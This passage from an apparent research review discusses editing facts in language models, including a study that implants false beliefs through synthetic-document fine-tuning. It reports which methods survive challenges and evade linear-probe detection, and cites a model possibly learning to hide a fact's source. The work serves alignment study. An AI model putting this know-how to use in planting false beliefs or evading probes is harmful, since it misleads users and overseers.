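| Two-hop prompt, later layers | 28.4 |

Changing only the layers or only the prompt made little difference, but changing both added 12.5 points. If the two effects were independent, the total would have been about 17 percent, so in this case the gain depended on changing the layers and the prompt together.

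Practice at combining facts looks more like a separate cause, since CaKE raised LLaMA-3's score well above its level before editing. Practice answers also accounted for most of SIDE's gain on MULFE. A tester can measure this effect by asking the edited model two-hop questions about old facts the edit didn't touch. If those scores rise as much as the scores on edited facts, the training has mainly taught the model to answer two-hop questions. If only the scores on edited facts rise, and the model also passes the tests for shortcuts, the edit itself has become more usable.

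## Whether the model acts on an edited fact and defends it

At all four ranks, the tester asks a question about the edited fact and checks the answer. This doesn't test whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it, or keeps to it when challenged. Someone who knows that Mara Lindqvist worked for Harbour Radio in Oslo might suggest her when a colleague needs a journalist who knows the city, and wouldn't change their mind just because somebody said "Are you sure?" The four ranks also don't show whether the model represents the edited fact internally in the same way as facts from its ordinary training.

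Slocum and colleagues test all three, under the names generality, robustness and internal representation, and call the combination "belief depth". In October 2025 they reported implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. The facts come in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
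| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each fact. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split a description of the false world into single-sentence claims and made each claim an edit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 documents per fact, averaging about 500 tokens each and costing about $80 in all to generate.

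Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers discarded unclear answers, so the score is

belief rate = (answers that fit the false fact) / (answers that fit either fact)

Excluding unclear answers from the belief rate can make a weak edit look strong. If four answers fit the false fact, one fits the true fact and five are unclear, the belief rate is 80 percent, even though only 40 percent of all answers fit the false fact. The rate also excludes refusals. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the unedited model declined to answer half the time and the document-trained model a fifth of the time.

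### Using the fact without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues test generality in three ways. For the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, the tests include:

- Downstream tasks: write code for a smart oven, or build a web page with a recipe.
- Causal implications: which temperature-related safety rules does a commercial bakery need?
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few assumptions: how much do bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment? (The temperature affects how long an oven lasts.)

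Prompting and document training both did well, except that egregious facts often failed to affect downstream tasks. AlphaEdit did badly. Document training sometimes changed answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Document-trained models also gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the training documents were in English.

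Such tests are hard to write well, as the published examples show. One false fact is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the document-trained model built this effect into its code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. But the task description already mentioned that small traders seemed to place orders around certain percentage levels, which comes close to stating the fact.

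A Fermi question about the same fact asked how much tuition revenue universities in the north-eastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The document-trained model and the prompted model both relied on the false finding, but the first estimated $66 million and the second $23 million. The AlphaEdit model estimated about $23 million. Most of the difference came from class sizes, which the document-trained model put at 68 students and the other two at 20 and 25. The judge can detect that an answer mentions the finding, but the estimate is poor evidence that the model used it. A better question would ask for a quantity that the false fact changes by a known factor. For example, doubling the distance between two objects makes gravity four times weaker under the real law and eight times weaker under an inverse cube law.

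### Defending the fact under challenge

Prompting and document training gave similar results on generality, but they came apart when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They used three challenges:

- A system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The model had to say what was false in a text that agreed with the implanted fact.
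- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

Document-trained models kept to most of their implanted facts in all three tests, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. One false claim was that Kansas voters narrowly approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. In reality, 59 percent voted against it. When told to doubt their training, the document-trained model repeated the false result and the prompted model gave the true one. In the debate, the prompted model eventually apologised and accepted that its account was "problematic".

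The Kansas debate was not a very hard test, because Claude mainly argued that such a narrow vote couldn't have had such rapid legal effects, which is a weak argument even against a false story. Stronger evidence had much more influence. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, document-trained models abandoned many of their false ones. But a search result supporting the false fact also persuaded the unedited model, so this mostly shows that models trust search results. Anyone who wants an implanted fact to survive in an agent with web access would have to keep the agent from seeing pages that contradict it.

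A model could also pass these tests by pretending to believe the false fact. To check this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend the false fact was true, then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and past events, this model abandoned the false fact much more often than the document-trained model did. This is some of the best evidence that document training does more than teach a model to play a role.

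None of the ways Slocum and colleagues lengthened a model's reasoning consistently lowered its belief rate. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, two from each grade except the events after the cutoff, and made the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while telling it to look for contradictions. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. In the previous section's tests, however, AlphaEdit's edits to Qwen3 often failed when the model reasoned first. The two results aren't directly comparable because the facts and questions differed, but they suggest that the editing method affects whether a model still accepts a false fact after reasoning.

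### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

Document training failed mainly on egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when shown a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model identified the law as false.

Training had evidently not erased the real law. The model seems to have kept both versions and used one or the other depending on how the question was asked. A physics problem resembles the training documents, which routinely apply the false law, while a request to find an error leads the model to compare the text with everything else it has learned. The critique prompt assumes that something is false, which could push a model to reject a claim it would otherwise accept, but that alone wouldn't explain why it picked out the implanted law. In the Kansas case, the document-trained model responded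 to the same kind of prompt with a confused complaint about when a ban took effect, and it still said that the amendment had passed.

Another test gave the model full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked which was correct. Edits that inserted egregiously false facts did poorly on this test too. Open questions alone would not have revealed this, because the model's answers to them largely followed the false law.

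Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well each edit would succeed from the probability that the model, before training, gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained roughly 60 percent of the variation in success between facts on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a much weaker predictor.

### Why document training works

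The method succeeded partly because the documents were varied. When the total was fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document hardly affected results on direct questions but greatly improved the generality scores. Models usually began to accept a fact after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, though egregious facts needed more. For one egregious fact, the belief rate on open questions was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

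The documents didn't have to look trustworthy. Replacing the invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference. Stating the fact directly and agreeing with the description of the false world did help. Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily recognise it when asked whether the documents were reliable.

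The method did fail when the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that the false facts were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This fits the result, and may also explain why a model so easily abandons a fact given in a prompt, since it can treat the fact as part of a role.

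The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but it gives less evidence about how deeply AlphaEdit could implant a simple fact. Many claims in these descriptions, such as the exact margin of the Kansas vote, don't fit the triples that AlphaEdit needs. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help.

Document training also has side effects that the belief rate doesn't measure. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it brought up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding web texts to the training data and a special marker to the start of each document made this much rarer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that training on documents about a single false fact also made a model worse at telling real things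 from invented ones. The study measured the average probability that the model gave to real things being real, minus the average it gave to invented things being real. For invented companies, rivers, minerals and the like, this difference fell from 0.94 to 0.62, almost entirely because the model accepted more things that don't exist.

### Probes of internal representations

A model's answers can't fully separate accepting a fact from going along with it, so Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the model. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. If h is the state at the end of a statement, the probe computes

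p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and learns the weights w and the constant b from examples. The researchers trained it on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named entity is a company or a plant. They then gave it pairs of statements, one with the implanted fact and one with the original. A pair counted as a success only if the probe classified the implanted fact as true and the original as false.

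Prompted models and models trained on documents both did well on this test, except with the most egregious facts. But the prompted models gave up the same facts when challenged, so passing the test is weak evidence of a lasting change. The probe may detect which answer the model currently treats as correct, regardless of why it does so.

The second test was stricter because its probe, unlike the first, could learn to recognise implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts to separate true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training text.

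This probe identified most of the false facts, but it failed on all the document-trained facts about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events. For the facts it failed on, the researchers found no linear difference from real knowledge, although another kind of probe might find one.

A detectable difference does not prove that the model rejects a fact, because the probe may have been reacting to the style of the synthetic documents. The probe had partly learned to distinguish normal things from surprising ones, and the documents used words for surprise far more often than web text did.

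### Whether "belief" is the right word

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by these tests and cite philosophical work on attributing beliefs, including Daniel Dennett's. For Dennett, calling something a belief is justified if it helps to predict behaviour. The Kansas fact meets that standard, because saying that the model believes the amendment passed correctly predicts how it answers direct questions, responds to warnings and argues in debate.

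The word "believes" works less well for gravity. Saying that the model believes in an inverse cube law predicts its physics answers but not its critique, and saying that it doesn't believe in one predicts only the critique. People can hold inconsistent beliefs too, so the inconsistency doesn't rule out the word. But a single verdict would hide the most useful result, which is the kind of question that changes the answer. Prompting raises the same difficulty, because it passes the generality tests and the first probe but fails under challenge. Testers should therefore report the three properties separately.

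Maximum robustness is also an odd goal, because a sensible person gives up a false belief when shown good evidence, and a model that never gives way doesn't treat the fact as a belief in that sense. The fairest standard is how firmly the same model defends a true fact of similar importance. If it would abandon the real result of another state's referendum after two objections, it shouldn't have to defend the Kansas result for longer.

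The scores also depend on what the judge counts. A judge can more easily tell that a trading algorithm mentions the Fibonacci finding than whether the finding changed the design. Running the same task on an unedited model, and comparing the designs as well as the wording, would help show whether it did. Claude 4 Sonnet was both the judge and the opponent in the debates, and other Claude models wrote the prompts and most of the documents, so the results depend heavily on one family of models.

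### False facts supplied in the prompt

Training a separate model on thousands of documents for every fact is slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, published in November 2026, tries to replace this with a single training run that covers many facts. During training, each fact is stated inside a special tag in the prompt, followed by its documents. At test time, the researchers put a fact that wasn't in the training data inside the tag and use the model normally.

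Their belief rate is stricter than that of Slocum and colleagues. An answer counts only if it follows the fact and never refers to the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning, and unclear answers stay in the total. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 9 percent before training to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000, with each tenfold increase beyond 100 adding about 10 points.

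On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model came close to models trained on documents about the fact, except for events after the cutoff. It did less well on downstream tasks, where it often mentioned the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, followed the stated fact about 90 percent of the time, but at most 20 percent of the time without citing the prompt. It seems to have treated the fact mainly as an instruction.

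The trained model showed a clearer weakness when the user pushed back. The user first asked whether the fact was accurate, then said that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references and told the model to correct itself. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the fact at the start and still asserted it at the end. Across 80 facts with four conversations each, the original Qwen3-8B succeeded in 0.6 percent of conversations and the trained model in 47 percent. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt raised this to 55 percent. In a comparison on 25 facts, models each trained on documents about a single fact resisted push-back better than either version of the trained model.

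The 47 percent combines two kinds of failure, because some models may never have asserted the fact in the first place. To measure persistence alone, a tester should divide by the conversations that began with the false answer:

persistence = (conversations that assert the fact at the start and the end) / (conversations that assert it at the start)

The false fact also stayed in the prompt, so the model could reread it before each reply, which a model with the fact in its weights could not do. The test therefore partly measures whether the model favours its prompt over the user.

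The researchers used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to check whether the model internally marked the fact as false. They used it to read the ten most likely words from the middle layers, then counted how many were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.01 for both.

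Two other results weaken this evidence of acceptance. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may partly have suppressed the model's usual signs of disbelief. Before the reward training, the count for a fact also had almost no relation to how well the model defended it (a correlation of 0.03). After the reward training, the model defended facts with higher counts less often (−0.37), as one would expect. But that training had penalised the model for revealing where the fact came from, so it may have taught the model to hide the source without making it more convinced.

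### Medical updates in MedKIT

Acting on a new fact matters most when the old one could harm someone. MedEditBench (2026) tests edits with medical questions. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as testing whether models can reason with a new fact, without separate tests of rewording or open-ended use. The paper's own benchmark, from September 2026, covers all three. It contains 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments from HemOnc.org, a database based on published studies. In one, the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL, another combination, for patients with colon cancer who have already had their main treatment.

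MedKIT asks about each comparison in five main formats:

- Update: is FULV superior to IFL, inferior, or no different?
- Lexical: the same question in other words
- Relational: the same question with the treatments swapped, so that "inferior" becomes "superior"
- Compositional: compare the two treatments in free text
- Operational: recommend a treatment for this condition, with drugs, doses and timing

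The operational prompt names neither treatment, which makes it the closest of the five to Slocum and colleagues' downstream tasks.

Thede and colleagues tested 12 methods on five models with 4 or 8 billion weights. They used 283 updates from 2025 onwards, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and applied them in 48 weekly batches. The table shows the change from before each update, averaged over the five models. SEEKR is a form of fine-tuning that repeats some earlier examples, and MEMOIR stores edits in an added memory. The last two rows are upper bounds, measured with the updates given in the prompt.

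| Change in score (percentage points) | Update | Lexical | Relational | Compositional | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| Search for relevant studies (BM25) | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct comparison in the prompt | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
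| Study's abstract in the prompt | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

SEEKR and MEMOIR worked well when the wording changed and partly worked when the treatments were swapped. No method meaningfully improved free comparisons or recommendations. GRACE again worked only with the original wording.

Before any update, the models answered about 40 percent of the relational questions correctly. In 43 percent of the benchmark's comparisons, the answer is "no difference", which stays the same when the treatments swap places. A model that memorised each answer and ignored the order of the treatments would therefore score about 43 percent. SEEKR reached about 67 percent, so it must often have taken the order into account. It also gained more than models given the correct comparison in their prompt, so its lower score on the relational questions than on the lexical ones isn't good evidence that it learned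 the fact poorly.

The failure on free comparisons is more surprising because, despite the name "compositional", the task requires no second fact. The prompt gives the condition, both treatments and the outcome to compare, and the model only has to write the comparison in sentences instead of choosing one of three labels. With SEEKR, the models answered about 99 percent of the original questions correctly, but only three of the five improved on this task, each by less than 5 points. They seem to have learned which label follows a certain kind of question without connecting it to what they write about the treatments. The starting score was already 67 percent because the judge gives partial credit, but models that could read the correct comparison still gained 20 points.

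To make a recommendation, the model has to get from a condition to a treatment, whereas the update question names both treatments and the model only has to compare them. Making a recommendation therefore resembles answering the reversed questions that edited models usually fail. The scoring also hides small improvements, because an answer that mentions neither treatment gets half marks, and either treatment is acceptable for a "no difference" comparison. Even so, putting the study's abstract in the prompt raised the score by 40 points, so there is a lot of room for an edit to improve it.

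Search with BM25, a standard method that matches words, returned the right study among its top three results for 40 percent of the update questions. It never did so for the recommendations, because those prompts didn't contain the treatment names.

GPT-4o scored the free-form comparisons and recommendations, and two clinicians scored 100 of the answers to check its scores. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the clinicians' average was 0.83 for comparisons and 0.64 for recommendations, about as close as the clinicians were to each other (0.76 and 0.62). On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's average error on recommendations was 0.43 points when the clinicians agreed and 1.32 when they didn't. These results support using GPT-4o to compare methods, but a high score isn't evidence of safe advice because the scoring doesn't cover doses or whether a drug is unsuitable for the patient.

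The methods also differed in how well they retained earlier updates and how much they damaged unrelated knowledge. On questions about earlier updates, SEEKR's gain fell from 51 to 30 points and MEMOIR's from 47 to 17. MEMIT and AlphaEdit lowered scores on unrelated cancer questions by 27 and 38 points, so their poor recommendations partly reflect general damage. SEEKR's average loss on those questions was only 4 points, almost all of it in one medical model.

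The 12 methods did not include document training of the kind Slocum and colleagues used. Such training might do better on recommendations, because its documents can present a treatment from many angles, including what a doctor should prescribe. But MedKIT applies a few new facts every week, and generating tens of thousands of documents for each would be expensive. The documents would also have to leave out the recommendations that the test asks for.

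The same pattern appeared outside medicine. Thede and colleagues tested four of the methods on two of the models, using WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of changing facts from Wikidata. All four methods raised scores on the original questions by 38 to 75 points, but none raised scores on multi-hop questions.
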